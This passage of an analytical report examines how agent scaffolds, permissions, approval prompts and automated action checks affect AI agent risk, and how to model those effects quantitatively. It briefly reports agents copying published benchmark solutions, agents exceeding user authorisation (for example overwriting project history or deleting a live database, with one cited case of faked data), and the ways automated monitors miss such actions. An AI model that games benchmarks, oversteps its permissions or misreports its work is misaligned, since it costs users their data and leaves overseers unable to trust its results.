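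Incident reports also overrepresent agents with broad access. Suppose 1,000 companies give their agents full access to live data, another 1,000 give them only a test copy, and the agents in each group send a total of ten mistaken delete commands. The first group loses ten databases, and some of those losses reach the news. The second group replaces ten test copies, which nobody reports. Readers might conclude that agents with full access make more mistakes, even though both groups made the same number.

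Even a clear pattern in the reports can mislead. Suppose nine out of ten incidents involved agents with full access. That would be strong evidence against full access only if a much smaller share of the agents without incidents had it.

The recorded damage can also be wrong. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says Grigorev lost the data, although he got it back a day later. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) similarly refers to permanent data loss. An analyst who judged severity from these entries would overestimate both losses.

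### How well people review approval prompts

Companies that run agents can also see the uneventful sessions, and Anthropic has published some figures from Claude Code. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

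A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve those 97. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they saw no danger in it.

An experiment provides more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a language model that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The published totals imply these results:

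| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 percent. Together, they would have caught only six more commands than the check alone.

Anthropic attributes poor review to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each approval prompt as they see more of them. Nearly every prompt is for a harmless action, and each one interrupts the work, so people start approving out of habit. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

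Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because the testers missed about 83 percent even near the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may have cared less because the project wasn't theirs. Developers protecting their own data could do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study when it made the automated check the default.

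Frequent prompts can also lead users to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point disabled permission checks or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks disabled. Prompting too often can therefore result in less oversight than prompting rarely.

Isolation makes many permission prompts unnecessary, because a command that can affect only the project folder needs less review. Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84 percent, so a session with 100 prompts would have about 16. If the testers' results apply to real users, most sessions would then have few enough prompts for people to catch more dangerous commands, though they would still miss most of them. The larger benefit is probably that isolation limits the damage a missed command can do.

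#### Automated checks in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This 2.6-fold difference isn't a reliable estimate of the check's effect, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

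The check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17 percent, or about nine actions, though with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

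### Network access on benchmarks

Permissions can change what an agent does as well as how much damage it causes. Benchmarks show this more clearly than incidents do, because researchers can give agents the same tasks with and without access. For example, agents with web access looked up the published fix 71 percent of the time in the early runs that Liu and Han discarded.

Dan and colleagues found the same problem while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. One frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site that hosted the solutions, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the successes had depended on access to the site. They also cite a separate revision of the benchmark in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Random variation between reruns would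 produce roughly equal numbers in each direction.

Agents varied widely in how often they used the network. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs, or 5 percent, and downloaded the project it was working on in 25 runs. The benchmarks and scaffolds differ from those in Liu and Han's study, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the model alone.

Looking up a published fix would be sensible in ordinary work. It is a shortcut here only because the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can find the solution itself. The agents used the means available to pursue the goal they had been given. A company that gives an agent more access should expect it to find new ways to reach its goal, including some the company wouldn't have approved.

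Dan and colleagues also removed the original benchmark's instruction not to edit the tests. Their version instead reverses any such edits before grading, so the result no longer depends on whether the agent leaves the tests alone.

### The cost of narrow permissions

Restrictions also stop agents from doing legitimate work. Eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a public web service for grading, so Liu and Han left them out when they cut off the network. OpenCode's search tools download a component the first time they run, so they would have failed if the researchers hadn't installed it in advance. A company that blocks network access could see similar failures and wrongly blame the model.

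Blocking changes to file permissions had a similar drawback in the fault-injection study by Kaynar and colleagues, where DeepSeek-V4 recovered from denied access far more often without the block.

Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration, and that tasks requiring the network or the rest of the computer may not run at all. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent executes runs inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent.

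Automated checks sometimes block safe actions. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4 percent across 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, a task with 200 calls would have a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

After such a block, the agent usually has to retry once, because it receives the reason and looks for another approach. Waiting for a person can take much longer. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes, but those who adopted it may already have been the heavier users.

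Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on the loss it prevents. Grigorev saved $60 to $120 a year by combining two projects. If losing the database had cost him $5,000, keeping the projects separate would have paid for itself by preventing one such loss every 40 to 80 years.

A scaffold can avoid some of the downside by requiring approval only for riskier actions. The refund agent could look up charges and issue small refunds without asking, but need a person's approval to delete records or send a large payment. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with the automated check turned on.

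## Can scaffold effects become factors in a risk model?

Analysts can't yet assign a whole scaffold a reliable number by which to multiply an agent's failure rate, because the same change of scaffold reduces failures for some models and increases them for others. Individual parts of a scaffold are easier to include. Existing risk equations have terms for the size of a loss, which permissions limit, and for the frequency of faults, including tool faults.

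### Three ways to treat a whole scaffold

The case for a general multiplier is that companies combine many models with many scaffolds and will deploy most of the combinations untested. An analyst who uses no multiplier for an untested combination is in effect using a multiplier of 1, which may be a worse guess than a rough average.

Human reliability analysts once faced a similar choice. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, explain that analysts using many early methods matched each new task to a list of tasks with known error rates. This was inflexible and led to mismatches. Methods built on performance-shaping factors applied to more situations, and analysts using them agreed more often.

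Zhang, Xu and colleagues come closest to this position, although they call for disclosing scaffolds, not for a multiplier. If scaffolds affect long tasks as much as models do, a risk estimate based only on the model leaves out a major cause of failure. They cite Grok 4, which passed 58.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent and 72 to 75 percent in its developer's own scaffold, where it therefore failed 32 to 40 percent fewer tasks. But they expect a scaffold's effect to vary between models. A scaffold that makes an agent check its work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

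Gringras instead considers testing every configuration a minimum requirement. In that study, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variance in safety outcomes, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. Yet map-reduce scaffolding shifted the sycophancy results of Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions, with a 35.6-point difference between the two changes. Training can make such differences worse. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

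Testing every model in every scaffold takes many measurements. Covering ten models, seven scaffolds and five kinds of work would take 350. Popular scaffolds also get more than two new versions a day, so most results will describe a version that users have already replaced.

The simplest approach is to leave scaffolds out of the model, and Liu and Han's reruns are the best argument for it. If changing the scaffold alters about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, a scaffold factor makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, in which five scaffolds differed by at most 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models differed by up to 16.8 points in the same scaffold.

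A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large, as in Arjmandi's two comparisons, where the intervals were about 11 and 17 points wide. To justify leaving a scaffold out of the risk model, an analyst has to show that its effect is small. In an equivalence test, the analyst sets the largest difference that would be harmless and checks that the whole interval lies within that limit. Gringras allowed 2 points in either direction, and Liu and Han checked limits of 2, 3 and 5 points.

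Percentage points are a poor unit for these limits when an agent rarely fails. A scaffold that raises the failure rate from 5 percent to 7 percent causes 40 percent more failures, but would still be within a limit of 2 points.

### What current risk models do

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of triggering events × probability that the whole sequence follows × harm

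They tested the method mainly on cyberattacks by people who use AI. For each type of attack, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then use evidence such as benchmark scores to judge how AI changes these numbers. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses scores from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

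Scaffold quality can affect the estimate even though it is not one of the four quantities, because every benchmark score comes from a model in some scaffold. If attackers have a better scaffold than the evaluators did, the estimate will be too low. The error can also grow with each stage of an attack. Suppose an agent completes each of four stages 40 percent of the time in the evaluators' scaffold and 55 percent in the attackers'. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds 2.6 percent of the time in the first case and 9.2 percent in the second, or 3.6 times as often. A better scaffold therefore increases the risk from misuse, although it reduces the risk from a refund agent.

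*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and considers risks from the whole AI system, including its tools, scaffold and interfaces. This fits the idea of testing each pair, but the paper sets out open questions and gives no figure for a scaffold's effect on risk. It also describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors examine a system's capabilities and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). The method produces broad bands of risk instead of precise probabilities.

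Official guidance is less specific. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend assessments of large-scale risks but mostly leave the method open. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and experts have not agreed on what such modelling would involve.

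Researchers' proposals for evaluations deal with scaffolds more directly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues want the scaffold identified alongside every published score. To compare models, they would either use the same scaffold throughout or vary the scaffolds systematically and report how much of the variation in scores each source explains.

### SPAR-H's multipliers for interface quality

SPAR-H, the human reliability method with eight performance-shaping factors, has four levels of interface quality. Boring and Blackman trace most of its multipliers to THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates in nuclear plants.

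| Interface | Multiplier | Error rate for an action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.05 | Handbook rate for a control that works against operators' expectations |
| Poor | 10 | 0.01 | Handbook rate for unclear or ambiguous labels |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.001 | Handbook rate for clear labels |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.0005 | Expert judgement |

The multiplier for a poor interface is therefore one handbook rate divided by another, 0.01 / 0.001. SPAR-H uses the same multipliers for diagnosis, which has a baseline error rate of 0.01, even though the handbook entries behind them describe physical actions. With a misleading interface, the diagnosis error rate becomes 0.5.

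The multipliers also depend on which handbook entries the developers chose. In the 1995 version, a poor interface had a multiplier of 5 in an old plant, 3 in a refitted one and 2 in a new one. A later revision replaced all three with a single multiplier of 10, based on a different entry.

These multipliers can't carry over to agents, partly because agents' baseline failure rates are so different from people's. A person who makes one error in 1,000 actions can make ten times as many, but multiplying an agent's 30 percent task failure rate by ten would give 300 percent, which is impossible.

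The units also differ, because SPAR-H's rates apply to one action or diagnosis, while most agent failure rates apply to a whole task. The same tenfold increase in the error rate per step can multiply the task's failure rate by different amounts, depending on the starting rate. Suppose a task has 30 independent steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. Raising the error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the task's failure rate from 3 to 26 percent, a factor of 8.8. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the task's failure rate from 26 to 96 percent, a factor of only 3.7.

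People also share expectations about how controls work, but models may not. The handbook's multiplier of 50 applies to a control that "violates a strong population stereotype", such as a switch that turns the opposite way from what nearly all operators expect. A model's expectations depend on which tools appeared in its training. For example, Goose's lack of a file-reading tool caused errors for Qwen3.8-27B but not for other models, so no single quality rating for Goose's interface would hold for every model.

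### Testing whether a multiplier transfers

SafeActBench allows a direct test because Lin and colleagues ran all five models both in a shared scaffold, Inspect, and in their own families' scaffolds. The ratios and predictions here are this report's own calculations from the published success rates on all 656 cases. Each prediction is a model's failure rate in its family's scaffold multiplied by the average ratio for the other four models.

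| Model | Failures, family's scaffold | Failures, shared scaffold | Ratio | Predicted failures, shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.8% | 36.6% | 1.12 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 39.0% | 1.13 | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.0% | 42.5% | 1.15 | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 34.0% | 36.1% | 1.06 | 36.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 59.0% | 0.95 | 69.4% |

Moving to the shared scaffold increased failures for all of the first four models, by 6 to 15 percent and by 11 percent on average. An analyst who applied that average to GLM-5.2 would predict a failure rate of about 69 percent, but the observed rate was 59 percent. Assuming no scaffold effect would have given 62 percent, which is much closer.

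The multiplier improves the predictions for the other four models. Across all five, compared with assuming no effect, it reduces the average error by a negligible amount, from 3.8 to 3.6 points, and almost doubles the largest error, from 5.5 to 10.4 points. A risk analyst may care more about the largest error than the average.

GLM-5.2's result is unlikely to be due to chance, because its difference between scaffolds was statistically significant on the 570 interactive cases. On those cases, the same method would predict a failure rate of 79 percent, while Lin and colleagues observed 65 percent. DeepSeek's difference was also significant but in the opposite direction, so a rule that dropped every effect within the range of chance would leave these two conflicting effects.

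This is a demanding test, because the five family scaffolds are different products. A multiplier for switching between two specific scaffolds might transfer better. But in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which used the same scaffolds for every model, the ratio of Pi's failure rate to OpenCode's still ranged from slightly below 1 to 1.9.

### A log-odds model with an interaction

A statistical model can include both a general scaffold effect and each model's departure from it. Let p be the probability that a model fails a task in a given scaffold. Then

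log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + task + model + scaffold + (model × scaffold)

The left side is the log-odds of failure, and the last term is the interaction. The task term is higher for harder tasks, the model term for weaker models, and the scaffold term for scaffolds that cause more failures on average. Hardy and colleagues include two more interactions, because a scaffold or a model can also suit some tasks better than others.

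Expressing scaffold effects in log-odds keeps predicted failure rates from exceeding 100 percent. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises a failure rate of 0.1 percent to about 1 percent and a failure rate of 30 percent to 81 percent. SPAR-H uses the same formula when three or more conditions are unfavourable.

The change of scale does not solve the transfer problem. If the average change in log-odds for the first four models in SafeActBench is applied to GLM-5.2, the predicted failure rate is 66 percent, still well above 59. The interaction has to account for the rest. Across all five models, moving to the shared scaffold multiplies the odds of failure by an average of 1.11. GLM-5.2's interaction multiplies them by a further 0.78, which gives

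1.11 × 0.78 ≈ 0.87

This describes GLM-5.2 correctly only because Lin and colleagues tested it in both scaffolds. For a sixth model, the interaction is unknown, but the spread among the first five indicates how large it might be. If we treat the five as a random sample and ignore chance variation in their measured rates, the shared scaffold would multiply a new model's odds of failure by between 0.71 and 1.74, with 95 percent probability. If the new model failed on 35 percent of cases in its own scaffold, its predicted failure rate in the shared one would be between 28 and 48 percent. A general factor would have to include this whole range, so it would leave open whether the shared scaffold helps or harms.

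Estimating the model takes data with a particular structure:

- **Several models in the same scaffolds.** If every model runs only in its developer's scaffold, no analysis can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Hardy and colleagues note that statistical assumptions cannot fill gaps between groups of results that share no models or scaffolds.
- **More than two or three scaffolds.** The benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have too few.
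- **Reruns.** These separate luck from a real interaction.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks. A few well-chosen tests might be enough when agreement is high, but when it is low, the interaction between model and scaffold is too important to leave out, and an analyst should test the actual pair.

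### A place for each component

Analysts who use SPAR-H have found it hard to describe a whole interface with a single level, and a scaffold covers even more than an interface does. The parts of a scaffold affect different terms in Murray and colleagues' equation, so a risk model can treat them separately.

| Part of the scaffold | Place in the risk model | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | Triggering events | How often tasks meet each fault, and the harmful error rate with and without it |
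| Tool descriptions, tool sets and limits | Conditions on the error rate | Change in log-odds for each model |
| Context management | Condition on the error rate | Share of tasks that fill the window, and error rates before and after compaction |
| Approval prompts and automated checks | Probability that an error takes effect | Share of harmful actions they stop |
| Permissions and backups | Harm | Average and largest loss per error |

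The risk model needs a separate factor for how often tools fail, which a company can take from its production records. When the company changes payment providers, it can then update that number without retesting how the agent responds to each fault.

Tool descriptions and context management change the chance of an error on a given step, much as labels do for a human operator. Their effects belong in the log-odds model, with separate values for different AI models. The effect of context management should apply only to tasks long enough to fill the context window. Compaction can also be a triggering event when it removes an instruction, as in the inbox experiment.

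Permissions belong in the risk model's harm term, because a multiplier on the failure rate would not distinguish deleting a test database from deleting a live one.

In an invented example of this separation, a shop's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. In 96 percent of them, the tools work and the agent attempts a wrong refund 0.1 percent of the time. In the other 4 percent, the payment service returns an incomplete list of charges, and the agent attempts a wrong refund 2 percent of the time. The agent therefore makes 96 wrong attempts when the tools work and 80 when the list is incomplete, for a total of 176, with an average loss of $140 each.

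| Change | Wrong attempts | Average loss | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | $140 | $24,640 |
| A clearer description halves errors when the tools work | 128 | $140 | $17,920 |
| The payment service returns half as many incomplete lists | 138 | $140 | $19,320 |
| A $100 limit lowers the average loss | 176 | $60 | $10,560 |

The limit saves the most money but doesn't change how often the agent attempts a wrong refund. The shop couldn't tell from a single score for scaffold quality which change to make first.

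The parts of a risk model are not fully independent. Network access, for example, increases the possible harm and also changes what agents try to do. An analyst could also count the same problem twice. If a company measured its agent's error rate with real tools that sometimes fail, that rate already includes the effect of tool faults. The analyst should either use that rate unchanged or measure the rate without faults and add their effect separately.

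### How to measure the effects

A suitable study would run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Four models, four scaffolds and 150 tasks, with three runs of each combination, would take 7,200 runs. The tasks should come from the work the agents will do, in realistic proportions, because the best scaffold can depend on the mix of tasks.

In their medical experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the scaffold but kept the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds the same. Each scaffold kept its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules and output limits, since these are part of what the experiment compares. *EvoX* (2026) similarly distinguishes conditions that researchers control from behaviour that belongs to the scaffold, and it checks records of model calls to confirm that the controlled settings took effect.

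Three runs of 150 tasks give 450 attempts for each pair. If these were independent and agents failed about 30 percent of the time, the 95 percent interval for the failure-rate ratio between two scaffolds would extend by a factor of about 1.2 in each direction. With a failure rate of 5 percent, the factor would be about 1.8, and reducing it to 1.25 would take roughly 2,900 attempts per pair. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so after a few reruns to measure random variation, adding new tasks is usually more useful than further reruns.

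The study should record types of failure and weight them by harm:

harm per task = sum of (rate of each failure type × average loss from it)

The ratio of this figure between two scaffolds is more useful than the ratio of their failure rates, because the latter would not show a shift from acting too early to not acting, as happened with GLM-5.2. The losses should come from the company's own records where possible.

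Researchers should choose the weights, the harmless range and the main comparison before they see the results. Gringras listed 29 choices that could have affected the study's findings, and varying only nine of them produced 384 versions of the analysis. With that many versions, someone could find one that favours almost any scaffold.

The results then determine how to treat the scaffold:

- If the interval for the harm ratio lies within the harmless range for every model, the analyst can leave the scaffold out.
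- If the ratios are similar across models and the range predicted for a new model excludes 1, a general factor is justified, and the risk model should carry the whole range.
- In all other cases, the analyst should use the measured rate for the pair that the company will deploy.

On this rule, the change of scaffold in SafeActBench would need separate rates for each pair.

Every measurement is temporary because models and scaffolds are updated. A company can run fewer tests if it keeps the same version of the scaffold between them. It should measure the affected pair of model and scaffold again when it adopts a new model or changes the tools, permissions or compaction, because a scaffold that helped the old model can hold back a stronger one.

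For smaller updates, the company could use a fixed set of 200 tasks as an alarm. If the agent normally fails 5 percent of them, an alarm set at 16 failures would detect a doubling of the failure rate about 85 percent of the time. It would also go off in slightly fewer than one in 20 checks when the failure rate hasn't changed. With two releases a day, that is a false alarm about every 11 days, so the company should repeat the test before it rejects an update.
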